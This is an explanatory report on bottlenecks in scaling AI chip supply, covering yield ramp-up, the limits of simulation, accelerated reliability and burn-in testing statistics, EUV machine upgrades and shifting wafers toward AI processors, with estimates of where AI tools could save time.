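The first row roughly matches what the industry achieves now. Chipmakers take about a year to reach a commercial yield at advanced processes, compared with three to six months at older ones, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. A year is the lower end of Coleman's estimate. TSMC says the yield of its 2 nm process is improving faster than that of its 3 nm process did, although 2 nm uses a new type of transistor. Tom's Hardware suggests that ramping up several fab phases at once may have helped, because each phase produces its own defect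 data and TSMC can copy a fix from one phase to the others.

Processing wafers quickly does not guarantee working chips. In November 2026, Rapidus was reportedly struggling to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node, which put its plan for mass production in 2027 at risk (Shilov, 2026). SRAM is the memory inside a processor. Engineers use it as an early test of a process because it packs transistors densely in a regular grid, so they can see exactly which cells fail. Rapidus had shown working transistors 16 months earlier, which left enough time for about 33 successive 15-day runs or ten 50-day runs, although it may not have reached those speeds in practice.

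### Why simulation does not yet replace wafers

Coleman gives several reasons why engineers cannot simply simulate the yield. One is that steps interact in ways nobody has modelled, so a change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350. A process with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of steps, far too many to test one by one. Physics rules out interactions between most pairs, and a model could in principle predict the rest, but engineers lack the data because each measurement costs money and takes up machine time.

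Missing sensor data are a harder limit. If no instrument recorded the brief change in pressure that ruined a wafer, no analysis of the records will find it. A simulation of the intended process won't show a flake that fell off a worn seal, either. Better sensors would help, and AI could suggest where to put them, but the fab would still have to run wafers to collect the readings.

Coleman also says many faults appear only when a fab processes around 1,000 wafers a day. Rarity is only part of the reason. A fault that spoils one chip in 100 lowers the yield by one percentage point, and engineers have a 95% chance of seeing it within 300 chips, or five wafers with 60 chips each. A fault in one chip in 10,000 would take about 500 wafers to show up with the same probability, but it hardly affects the yield unless there are many others like it. Heavy use also causes problems, because residue builds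 up on chamber walls and supposedly identical machines start to perform differently. To learn about these problems, a fab has to run its machines hard for a while or have good data from another fab that has.

Quantum effects are the weakest of his reasons. Transistor design software already accounts for tunnelling, in which electrons leak through thin barriers. Quantum randomness does set one limit. At a typical EUV dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons land on each square nanometre, so a round hole 20 nm across receives about 6,300. That number varies randomly by about 1%, and the number the resist absorbs varies by a larger percentage. With billions of such features on a chip, a few will receive far too little light. No computer could predict which ones, but a good model of the resist could predict how many, which is usually enough for work on yield.

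Only two of the limits are limits in principle: nobody can predict individual random faults, and nobody can recover information that no instrument collected. Jim Shiely of Siemens EDA writes in *Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026) that simulation cannot replace measurements of real wafers, even though his company sells simulation software. He expects AI to choose which simulations and measurements to run, and thinks the bottleneck will shift to deciding which results to trust.

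Coleman's test, which requires AI to predict yield accurately without any wafer runs, is therefore stricter than necessary. An AI that halved the number of runs would fail the test but still save months at every new fab.

### Engineers against algorithms

The best-known experiment on this question is from 2023, when AI systems still had little knowledge of chipmaking. In *Human-machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, turned process development into a game. Players had to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A simulator that the company had calibrated on existing data replaced real wafers, so every player faced the same problem.

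Players submitted recipes, which are combinations of settings such as pressure, power and temperature, and saw the hole that each one would produce. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch another $1,000, close to real laboratory costs. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target. The human players were three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three people with no relevant experience. The computer players were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Each version played 100 times.

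| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| Best senior engineer | Met the target for $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | Beat $105,000 in 13 of 300 attempts |
| Engineer first, then the best algorithm | Median cost of $52,000 |

The engineers made rapid progress at first but struggled to meet all the requirements at once. The algorithms wasted their early trials on hopeless recipes but were better at the final adjustments. One algorithm that the researchers allowed to continue past the limit needed $739,000. Combining the two approaches worked only if the engineer handed over after gathering enough information for the algorithm but before spending too much.

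Halving the cost probably wouldn't halve the time. The engineers tried four recipes per batch on average, so $10,000 paid for two batches. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, so $10,000 paid for five batches, each of which has to wait for the one before. In a real laboratory, the cheaper method could take nearly as long. The game also covered only one etching step, so it left out the interactions between steps that worry Coleman.

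The algorithms were given no information about chemistry or plasma physics, so they needed an engineer to get them started. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with this information could take over from the engineer earlier. Today's AI models are trained on textbooks and much of the research literature, so they could probably handle the early stage far better than the algorithms of 2023. They still lack chipmakers' secret records, and Kanarik and colleagues argue that any model will need new data close to the target, where small effects start to matter.

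### AI in process development since then

Later work supports the idea that algorithms need more than statistics. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) presents a method that corrects its recipes automatically from feedback. It needed fewer rounds than either human engineers or Lam's combination of people and algorithms. Bayesian optimisation without human help did not find a correct recipe under the same conditions.

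AI can save the most time on work that doesn't involve handling wafers. Light bends around the edges of the patterns on a mask, so engineers distort those patterns in advance to make the printed shapes come out right. The only physical limit on how fast they can calculate these distortions is the speed of their computers. In *VPEvolve* (2026), an AI agent adjusts the settings of commercial software for this task and keeps notes on what has worked. The test covered 20 areas of a chip layout, each 10 microns across, with ten trials per area. The layouts came from an academic design kit for 45 nm chips, which are much simpler than leading-edge chips, and the results were evaluated in a simulator. An agent can run such trials day and night, but engineers first have to calibrate the simulator on real wafers.

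Virtual metrology saves measuring time in a similar way. Fabs can't practically measure every wafer after every step, so they train models to estimate the result from the machine's own sensor readings, as *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023) explains. Wafers whose estimates look normal can skip the measuring queue, and engineers notice sooner when a machine drifts. The models need real measurements for training, and they become unreliable when the machine behaves in ways the training data doesn't cover.

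Few measured results from leading-edge fabs are available, because chipmakers keep them secret. One exception is TSMC's figure of more than 20% for validating machines. Changing a process that is already in production requires approval from a review board, which takes nine to 12 months of planning experiments, running several lots and analysing them. McKinsey estimates that generative AI could cut this by up to 20%, or about two months, mainly by using earlier changes to decide how many lots to run and what to measure. Two successive runs of 120 days would take eight months on their own, so larger savings would require faster wafer processing or a board willing to approve a change after one run.

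## Burn-in and reliability tests that wait for failures

A chip that works when it leaves the fab may still fail a year later, and some faults in a new machine appear only after weeks of running. Coleman therefore lists equipment burn-in and reliability tests among the delays that AI cannot shorten. These tests are of three kinds, which differ greatly in length, and only the acceptance tests for new machines regularly delay new capacity.

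| Test | Typical duration | Effect on new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a new machine | Weeks to months | Delays it, because the fab can't rely on the machine until it passes |
| Burn-in of finished chips | Seconds to a couple of hours | Very little, if there are enough testers |
| Qualification of a process or product | About six weeks for the longest standard tests | Little, unless chips fail |

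### Accepting a new machine

In 2022, when ASML could not keep up with orders, it skipped some factory tests on many of its machines and left final testing for the customer's site. These "fast shipments" could get a machine adding to a fab's output up to a month sooner, according to Optics & Photonics News' *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*.

ASML took on part of the risk because it could not count the revenue until the customer formally accepted the machine. In July 2022, it expected fast shipments to delay about €2.8 billion of revenue until the following year, up from an earlier estimate of €1 billion (ASML, 2022). The customer took on the risk of faults turning up in its fab, as it does under ASML's shorter 2026 test protocol.

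### Burn-in of finished chips

The failure rate of a batch of chips usually follows a "bathtub curve". It starts high as chips with hidden defects fail, stays low for years, then rises as the remaining chips wear out. Burn-in targets the early failures.

According to Pancholi's *Product Burn-in Test Services* (2021), Amkor, a large packaging and testing company, burns in packaged chips at 95°C to 105°C and about 30% above their normal voltage. Most chips need between a few seconds and a few minutes of burn-in, and large ones may need a couple of hours.

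Burn-in testers handle many chips at once. A large one has six zones of 18 slots, and each slot holds from eight to about 200 chips. It could treat about 10,000 large processors a day, at eight per slot and two hours per batch. A fab that finished 1,000 wafers a day, with 39 working processors on each, would need four such testers. Burn-in could delay chips if nobody ordered the testers in time, but it does not limit how fast supply can grow.

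Chipmakers can drop burn-in on some mature processes and check only samples once they understand the early failures or have removed their causes. Dropping burn-in is harder for AI processors, because packages that combine chips from different processes need more complicated burn-in.

### Qualifying a process or a product

Qualification deals mainly with the other end of the bathtub curve, where chips wear out. The industry body JEDEC sets the usual tests in *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018). The main life test runs 231 chips, 77 from each of three production lots, for 1,000 hours at 125°C or more, and none may fail. The durations and sample sizes below are from that edition, which JEDEC replaced in 2025.

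| Test | Conditions | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating life | At least 125°C, powered | 231 | 1,000 hours |
| Early failures | At least 125°C, powered | Depends on the target | 48 to 168 hours |
| Storage | 150°C, unpowered | 75 | 1,000 hours |
| Humidity | 85°C, 85% humidity, powered | 75 | 1,000 hours |
| Humidity, harsher version | 110°C or 130°C, 85% humidity, powered | 75 | 264 or 96 hours |

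Engineers can run these tests at the same time, so the whole set takes about six weeks. For a new manufacturing process, they also test wear-out on special structures, such as single wires and transistors, before they test a working chip, according to the NASA presentation *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023). They don't have to repeat the wear-out tests for every product. A new chip design on a qualified process may need samples from only one lot instead of three. But the samples have to come from the site that will make the product, so a new fab must make its own even if it copies a process from another fab.

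The six-week life test usually runs alongside production. If a fab starts its first production wafers on the day the test begins, the test ends long before the wafers are finished three or four months later. Chipmakers call this risk production, because they may have to scrap the wafers if the test goes badly. A fab that started 1,000 wafers a day would have about 42,000 in process by the end of the test. The test would cause a delay only if wafers were finished much sooner. In a fab that processed wafers in 15 days and packaged the chips in another two weeks, the chips would be ready about two weeks before the test ended.

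A failed test causes a far longer delay. Engineers have to find the cause, change the process, make new wafers and restart the 1,000-hour test. Even with priority wafers that take 50 days, a second attempt adds at least 92 days.

### How six weeks can stand for nine years

Chipmakers can't wait ten years to learn whether a chip lasts ten years, so they raise the temperature, humidity, voltage or current. In most cases this makes the same failure happen sooner without changing its physics, according to Texas Instruments' *Reliability testing*. For temperature, engineers use a formula of the same form as the one for curing concrete:

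AF = exp[(E_a/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

AF is the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. T_use and T_stress are the chip's temperatures in use and under test, in kelvins. E_a is the activation energy of the failure process, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin.

JEDEC's example uses an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a use temperature of 55°C and a test temperature of 125°C. E_a/k is then 8,123 kelvins, and the difference in brackets is 1/328.15 − 1/398.15 = 0.000536. Their product, the exponent, is 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. A 1,000-hour test therefore equals 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

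The result depends heavily on the activation energy and on how hot the chip runs in use.

| Activation energy | What 1,000 hours at 125°C stand for, at 55°C in use | The same, at 85°C in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 1.4 years | 5 months |
| 0.7 eV | 8.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.1 eV | 107 years | 4.1 years |

For a processor that runs at 85°C around the clock, the standard test may cover little more than a year of use. Engineers can cover some of the remaining lifetime by testing at higher voltage, which speeds up many kinds of failure, and by using the separate tests on wires and transistors.

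A hotter test would also save time. At 150°C and 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor rises to about 260, so 300 hours of testing would replace 1,000. Engineers have already shortened the humidity test this way, without AI. According to JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, 96 hours at 130°C are equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85°C for parts that absorb moisture within a day.

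### What 231 chips without a failure prove

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, only that it is probably below some limit. If chips fail at a constant rate λ, the chance that n chips all survive T hours is e^(−λnT). The upper limit at 60% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 40%:

λ = −ln(0.4)/(nT) = 0.916/(231 × 1,000)

That is 3,967 failures per billion device-hours at 125°C. Dividing by the acceleration factor of 78 gives about 51 per billion device-hours at 55°C. At that rate, up to 45 processors might fail in a year in a data centre with 100,000. At 90% confidence, the limit rises to about 128 per billion device-hours, or 112 failures a year.

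Ruling out rarer faults requires testing many more chips. JEDEC lists how many chips must go through the early-failure test to show, at 60% confidence, that the failure rate is below a target.

| Target, in failures per million chips | Chips needed if none fail | Chips needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 229 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 916 | 2,022 |
| 100 | 9,163 | 20,223 |

By the same formula, showing that fewer than one chip in a million fails would require testing more than 900,000 chips. No analysis of 231 survivors can replace that test, because a sample that small will usually not contain a fault that rare.

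A chipmaker can sometimes save time by testing more chips. Running 2,310 chips for 100 hours gives as many device-hours as running 231 for 1,000, and puts the same upper limit on the estimated rate of random failures. But the shorter test would miss a part that wears out after 500 hours at 125°C, however many chips were in the oven.

The formula also helps explain why new types of machine need long acceptance tests. To show at 60% confidence that a machine averages 500 hours between breakdowns, engineers have to run it for 458 hours, or 19 days, without a breakdown. With ten identical machines, they could finish in two days. When they test the hundredth machine of the same type, they have records from the other 99, so they only need to look for faults specific to that machine.

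### Wires that break only in the test

Electromigration shows how a harsher test can mislead. Electrons flowing through a copper wire push its atoms along, and atoms pile up at one end. The other end comes under tension until a hole opens and the wire's resistance rises. Sapatnekar (2026), in *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*, gives the formula that most engineers use for the average time to failure, known as Black's equation:

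t = (A/jⁿ) × exp(E_a/kT)

Here j is the current density, T is the temperature, and A is a constant that engineers measure for each process. The exponent n is between 1 and 2. Engineers run test wires so hot and at such high currents that they fail within hours, then calculate how many years a wire would last in normal use. Some use tiny heaters to bring only the wires above 300°C, without also aging the transistors that supply the current.

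Small errors in the formula greatly change the predicted lifetime when test conditions are so far from normal use. Suppose a wire fails after 50 hours at ten times its normal current. Before any correction for temperature, that is equivalent to 500 hours of normal use if n is 1, and 5,000 hours if n is 2.

Testing at a higher current can also break short wires that would have lasted indefinitely in use. The atoms that pile up during electromigration push back against the flow, and in a short enough wire they stop it before a hole can open. Such a wire never fails from electromigration as long as its current density times its length stays below a threshold, but a test at ten times the current may exceed that threshold.

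Testing at high temperatures can make a chip look less or more reliable than it is. JEDEC warns that very hot storage tests can cause a type of void that would not form in normal use. It also warns that temperatures above 180°C can suppress stress migration, in which mechanical stress alone moves the metal, so a hotter test might pass a chip that later fails.

### Insulation that breaks without much warning

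Transistors also depend on an insulating layer only a few nanometres thick. Voltage slowly creates defects at random places in this layer, and when enough of them line up, current breaks through. In the newer "high-k" insulators of advanced transistors, breakdown comes early and failure times vary widely, according to *Investigation of Dependence between Time-zero and Time-dependent Variability in High-k NMOS Transistors* (2016).

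The spread matters because a chip has billions of transistors, so the weakest ones decide how long it lasts. Engineers usually describe the share that has failed by time t with a Weibull distribution:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

where η is the time by which 63% have failed, and β is larger when the failures fall closer together. If β is 2, one transistor in a million has failed by a thousandth of η. If β is 1, that happens by a millionth of η. A test of a few hundred transistors measures η well but says little about the first failures in a billion.

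Engineers also have to extrapolate from the test voltage to the lower operating voltage, and they have disagreed about which formula to use. The time to breakdown is proportional to V⁻ⁿ under a power law and to e^(−γV) under an exponential law, where V is the voltage and n and γ are constants fitted to the data. The next table shows both laws fitted to the same two invented measurements.

| Voltage | Time to breakdown, power law | Time to breakdown, exponential law |
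|---|---|---|
| 1.5 V (measured) | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1.2 V (measured) | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 1.1 V | 600 hours | 460 hours |
| 1.0 V | 4,300 hours | 2,200 hours |
| 0.8 V (in use) | 49 years | 5 years |

The two laws fit the measurements equally well, but their predictions of how long the insulation lasts in use differ by a factor of nine. *Current Overview of Statistical Fiber Bundles Model and Its Application* (2021) favours the power law and cites experiments by several groups that support it, although some older data fit either law reasonably well. A chipmaker with a new insulator still has to measure how strongly its lifetime depends on voltage.

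### Predicting a lifetime from its first days

AI could shorten a life test if it could predict the result from early measurements. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) describes models that predict battery life using measurements from the first three weeks of ageing, just under 18% of the average battery's life. The same share of a 1,000-hour test would be about a week.

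How well this could work for chips depends on the type of failure. The voltage at which a transistor switches on drifts gradually as the transistor ages. If the drift grows with roughly the fifth root of time, which is typical, it increases by only 43% between hour 168, the end of the first week, and hour 1,000, so an early reading is informative. A wire's resistance hardly changes until a hole opens, so first-week measurements are of little use for predicting failure. Insulation breakdown is also hard to predict, though leakage sometimes rises beforehand.

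Even gradual drift is hard to predict for the rare chips that matter most. In Sommeregger and Pilz's *Quality Control of Lifetime Drift in Discrete Electrical Parameters in Semiconductor Devices* (2025), the target is that no more than one shipped chip in a million drifts outside its specification. A typical data set has measurements at 0, 168, 500 and 1,000 hours from 77 chips, far too few to observe such rare cases. Sommeregger and Pilz therefore pool the changes from all the chips and assume that chips with different starting values drift in similar ways. They also measure unstressed chips each time, because much of the apparent drift in one of their examples came from the measuring equipment. Their model helps the German chipmaker Infineon, where Sommeregger works, set stricter limits for the chips it ships, but it needs the results of the 1,000-hour test.

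### Faster calculations and slower evidence

The most impressive error rates in this field come from comparisons with other calculations. In *SMART*, Esshaghi, Es'haghi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how ageing and manufacturing differences slow a circuit. On a standard set of benchmark circuits, it cut analysis time by 94.54%, making it about 18 times as fast as earlier methods, with an average error of 1.63%. Engineers could use it to compare many more designs before making one.

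*Accelerating NBTI Aging Evaluation via Physics-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2026) describes another model, which reproduces how a transistor's current changes over 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of stress. Its error on a logarithmic scale was 0.0291, which is about 3% or 7% of the current, depending on whether the researchers used natural or base-10 logarithms. But 17 minutes is a short test, and the paper compares the model with a physical simulation, so any mistake in the simulation would carry over to the model.

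Predictions for hardware in real use are less accurate. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2023) studied 154 circuit boards that had aged naturally. Each memory cell tends to start up as either 0 or 1, and ageing slightly changes that tendency. The paper's models used these patterns to estimate how long each board had been in use, and their mean error was 24%. Predicting when a chip will fail is also harder than estimating its past use.

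Calculation is no longer the main obstacle to predicting electromigration. Sapatnekar describes physical models that run quickly without machine learning and handle branched wires better than Black's equation. Chipmakers have yet to adopt these models widely, and few researchers have calibrated them against measurements of real wires. To improve predictions, an AI would first need measurements from more test wires.

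In the invented breakdown example, a test at 1.0 V would separate the two laws clearly but take three to six months. A test at 1.1 V would take less than four weeks, but the predictions differ by only 30% there, so it would need a large enough sample to tell them apart. AI could work out which mix of voltages, temperatures and sample sizes would distinguish the laws soonest.

A model would also learn more if some tests continued until chips failed. If all 231 chips in a test survive, the model has no failures to learn from. *Robustness Validation Semiconductor* (2015), from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, compares the usual pass-or-fail qualification to hiking in the dark near a cliff, because a pass does not show how much margin is left.

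Records from similar designs may save more time than better prediction. JEDEC already lets chipmakers replace some tests with data from products made by the same process. AI could search years of results for designs that share a new chip's weak points, and show which tests would add no new information. It could also spot a weak wire or insulator before the life test begins. In the earlier example, avoiding one failed qualification would save at least 92 days. Halving the test would save three weeks, often none of them on the critical path.

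### Who pays when a test is too short

The number of chips in a life test is partly a convention. Chen compares JEDEC's standard, which tests 231 chips for 1,000 hours, with an American military standard that tests 45 for the same time. If no chips fail and the acceleration factor is 78, testing 45 chips gives an upper limit of about 260 failures per billion device-hours, five times JEDEC's limit. For a single expensive component, JEDEC accepts a third of the usual sample, which triples its limit to about 153. An international standard from the IEC (2021) also lets manufacturers adjust sample sizes to reduce costs.

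The required lifetime is also a choice. An AI company that planned to replace its processors after four years would need only 450 hours of testing, instead of 1,000, at the acceleration factor of 78. But if the processors ran at 85°C, simulating the same four years would take about 3,600 hours of testing at 125°C, so a customer that needed only a short lifetime might still need a longer or harsher test.

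Chipmakers could also ship after 168 hours and let the test continue, which would get customers their first chips five weeks sooner. If a fault appeared later in the test, the chipmaker would have to recall up to five weeks of output. Those chips would have been faulty anyway, so the extra cost would be finding and replacing them in data centres, plus any damage they had done. Software could reduce the danger. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ways to make chips last longer, describes models that predict ageing while a chip is running, so that the chip can switch to gentler settings.

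Ending the test early is riskier, because a wear-out fault could affect every chip from the process and stay hidden until years' worth of chips were in use. The chipmaker would pay for replacements under warranty, and customers would bear the losses once the warranty expired. Making the replacements would also use wafers that could have gone toward additional AI chips.

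## Getting more chips from existing machines and factories

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, plans to make up for part of the shortage of new EUV machines by upgrading those that chipmakers already own, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Chipmakers can also keep machines running for more of the day, throw away fewer faulty chips, refit old production lines and make AI processors instead of phone chips. Most of these measures work faster than building a new production line, though many work only once. heise's *Lithography systems* reports that chips from a new line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine arrives.

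### Upgrading EUV machines

ASML's current standard model, the NXE:3800E, exposed 195 wafers an hour when it first shipped in 2024. ASML raised that to 220 in 2025 and has been bringing machines already in fabs up to the same speed (ASML, 2026). In April 2026 it announced an increase to 230. The 18% gain from 195 to 230 would add 3,500 wafers an hour across 100 machines, about as much as 15 new machines would.

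ASML's Dassen said in July 2026 that many upgrades are led by software and take little machine time, so customers get the extra output almost at once. This matters because an EUV machine loses output while it is stopped. If technicians had to stop a machine for two weeks to raise it from 195 to 230 wafers an hour, it would need 78 days to make up the lost output. If the same stop raised it only from 220 to 230, it would need ten months.

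Software-led upgrades are one of the best opportunities for AI in the whole supply chain. Writing control software is desk work, and a finished update can go to hundreds of machines without requiring new mirrors. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts on the July call, transcribed by StatementDog, that customers are already asking the company to develop upgrades faster and that it plans new ones for 2027 and 2028. ASML doesn't publish how much of the extra speed from upgrades comes from software and how much from new parts, so the size of the opportunity is unclear. Engineers also have to test each update on real machines, and no update can make a machine exceed the limits of its light source and moving parts.

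### Brighter light and faster models

Larger speed gains require a brighter EUV source, which exposes each wafer in less time. The speeds and dates below come mainly from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

| Standard EUV model | Wafers an hour | Year |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 160 | About 2021 |
| NXE:3800E | 195 at first, now 230 | 2024 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | 2027-2028 |
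| NXE:4200G | At least 300 | 2030-2031 |
| NXE:4200H | At least 330 | 2032-2033 |
| NXE:4600 | At least 400 | About 2031 or later |

ASML's date for reaching 330 wafers an hour is uncertain. In April 2026 the company gave 2031, but an ASML executive had told Reuters 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026). The extra speed depends on the 1,000-watt light source that ASML demonstrated in early 2026. The source fires about 100,000 tin droplets a second and shapes each droplet with two laser pulses instead of one. It is compatible with ASML's existing hardware architecture, according to TechSpot, so it may be possible to fit the source to some older machines.

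Going from 600 to 1,000 watts gives 67% more light but only 50% more wafers, because the machine also has to load, align and move each wafer. The time per wafer falls from 16.4 seconds at 220 wafers an hour to 10.9 seconds at 330. If the brighter source shortened only the exposure, the machine would be spending about 13.6 seconds on exposure and 2.7 on everything else at 600 watts. In practice, ASML also has to move the wafer and the mask faster during the exposure without losing accuracy. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, writes that source power will no longer limit throughput, which should eventually level off at 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

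At these power levels, masks also need better pellicles, the very thin membranes that keep particles off them. ASML's current pellicles let through just over 90% of the light at 380 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, while carbon nanotube pellicles let through up to 97% and withstand far more heat. EUV light crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to the mask and back. If those percentages are for a single crossing, switching to nanotube pellicles would raise the share that gets through from 81% to 94%, giving fabs 16% more light from the same source.

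The speed of ASML's best standard machine rose from 160 wafers an hour in 2021 to 230 in 2026, or about 7.5% a year. Reaching 330 by 2031 would continue that pace almost exactly. At the same rate, the machines would reach 400 wafers an hour around 2034 and 500 around 2037.

### Checking the 45% estimate

Dassen's figures for 2027, 30% more machines but about 45% more added wafer capacity, imply faster machines. The average machine shipped in 2027 would have to process about 12% more wafers than the average one shipped in 2026 (1.45/1.30 ≈ 1.12).

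The change in models can account for this. ASML is selling the last of its 3600Ds in 2026, and in 2027 it will ship mostly 3800Es and a few 3800Fs. If the 2027 machines average 230 wafers an hour, the 2026 machines must average 206, so roughly a third of them would be 3600Ds. That share is plausible, because Dassen told analysts that ASML had shipped quite a lot of the older model in the first half of the year.

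Ending sales of the 3600D provides a one-time gain. The next gain of this kind will come from the 3800F, which is 13% faster than the 3800E. ASML will probably need more than a year to switch production to the 3800F.

### Fewer exposures and longer running hours

An EUV machine's "wafers an hour" figure is the number of exposures it makes, and a leading-edge wafer goes through the machine many times. A machine that runs at 230 an hour for 90% of the day makes 4,968 exposures. If each wafer needs 20, that is enough for 248 finished wafers a day. If engineers could reduce that to 18, the same machine could handle 276, or 11% more.

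Better software can reduce the number of exposures needed to make a chip. ASML's subsidiary Brion makes programs that correct mask patterns so that a standard machine can print finer features. When the correction is good enough, one exposure can replace two. TSMC uses these techniques heavily, according to Tom's Hardware. AI is well suited to calculating the corrections, but engineers have to make a new mask and run wafers before they can rely on the results, so the benefit comes months later and mostly in new chip designs.

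High-NA machines can also replace several exposures with one. ASML says chipmakers have reported going from three EUV masks to one for some layers, and from 100 process steps to ten. If one exposure replaces three, a High-NA machine processing 175 wafers an hour would do as much on that layer as 2.3 standard machines processing 230 an hour each. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, Intel says that using High-NA for some layers has already increased the output of its existing machines, though Intel gave no figure.

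New types of machine gain the most from longer running hours. According to Bits&Chips, High-NA machines were available for use about 80% of the time earlier in 2026 and 84% in July. ASML's target is 90% by the end of the year, which would give 12.5% more running hours than at 80%. Going from 90% to 100% would add only another 11%.

As a rough guide for fabs in general, McKinsey estimates that AI could cut the downtime per failure by 30%. A machine that is down 10% of the time would then be down 7%, and its output would rise by about 3%. A fab could get this gain within months of introducing the software, but its total output would rise only if the improvement were on the machines that limit it. If the EUV machines speed up by 18% but the etching machines have only 5% to spare, the fab finishes 5% more wafers.

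### More working chips from each wafer

A higher yield adds chips without extra exposures. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI processors and the yield rises from 70% to 85%. The number of working processors per wafer rises from 42 to 51, so the fab supplies 21% more from the same number of wafers. The extra chips appear when the first wafers made with the improved process are finished, usually three or four months after the change, or sooner if the change affects only the last few steps.

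The possible gain in yield depends on the size of the chip. TSMC reported in 2020 that its 5 nm process had about 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre. If defects are scattered randomly, halving that number would raise yield much more for a large AI processor than for a phone chip.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.05 defects per cm² | Extra working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
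| 1 cm² | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 67% | 49% |

The 49% is an upper limit because chipmakers already sell some processors with defects. Nvidia's H100 has 144 computing blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so fixing a defect in a spare block doesn't increase the number of chips Nvidia can sell.

Yield can't go above 100%, so a fab at 85% can increase its output of working chips by at most 18%. Each new process starts again from a lower yield. Raising yield faster therefore delivers working chips sooner from every new process, but it mostly recovers output lost by changing processes.

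### Converting old lines and moving wafers to AI

TSMC is converting some of its 28 nm capacity at Fab 15, in Taiwan, to 3 nm, according to a TD Cowen analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026). The article doesn't give the number of wafers. Conversion saves the time needed to put up a new building, which helps a lot while chipmakers are short of cleanroom space. Even so, Edelman and Ho allow two years for a significant fab upgrade, most of it spent waiting for equipment.

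A 28 nm line has no EUV machines, so a converted line needs new ones just as a new fab does. The same analyst expects ASML to ship 88 EUV machines in 2027 and estimates that TSMC would like about 45 of them but could get 38. That would leave TSMC 16% short, and converting more floor space would only mean fewer machines per line. A 3 nm wafer also needs roughly twice as many patterned layers as a 28 nm one, so the same floor would finish perhaps half as many wafers. Carmakers and industrial firms still need the older chips, which limits how many lines TSMC can convert.

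Moving leading-edge wafers from phones and PCs to AI needs no new equipment. In the third quarter of 2025, smartphones brought in 30% of TSMC's revenue, and high-performance computing, which includes both AI processors and PC chips, brought in 57%. Revenue is only a rough guide to wafer use. If AI used 40% of leading-edge wafers and phones used 30%, giving a third of the phone wafers to AI would raise AI's supply by 25%. The most AI could gain from phones would be 75%, if it took all their wafers.

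A fab can't turn a half-finished phone chip into an AI processor, so it can only switch production on newly started wafers. Chips from those wafers are ready about four to six months later, including packaging. Switching is easiest when both products use the same process. Phone makers are now moving to 2 nm while the latest AI processors use 3 nm, which frees some 3 nm wafers without reducing phone production. To get more than that, AI companies have to outbid phone makers, many of which have supply agreements of their own. ASML said in April that the shortage was already constraining the markets for phones and PCs.

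### More computing power from each wafer

Chip designers can get more computing out of the same silicon. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100, joins two chips, each about the size of the H100's, and TSMC makes both products with closely related versions of its 4 nm process. The next table gives Nvidia's published speeds in trillions of calculations a second.

| | H100 | B200, per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
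| 16-bit numbers | 989 | 1,125 | 14% |
| Shortest numbers each supports (8-bit and 4-bit) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 127% |

At equal precision, the new design does 14% more computation in the same area. Most of the headline gain comes from using shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits. AI developers benefit from this only if a model still works well with four-bit numbers. Designers can halve that length only twice more, to reach a single bit. Moving to a finer manufacturing process adds further gains but requires more EUV exposures per wafer.

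The best-documented contribution from AI is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that it had:

- removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in its next AI processor
- sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%
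- found a better way of assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity

Google did not say how much area or power the circuit change saved. The other two gains are small percentages, but they came from chips that were already running, and 0.7% of Google's computers is a lot of hardware. AI systems have become much more capable since then, but their influence on chip design will take longer to reach data centres. A processor usually takes two years or more to go from first design to volume sales, so much of what AI contributed to designs in 2026 will reach customers in 2028.

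### When memory or packaging runs short

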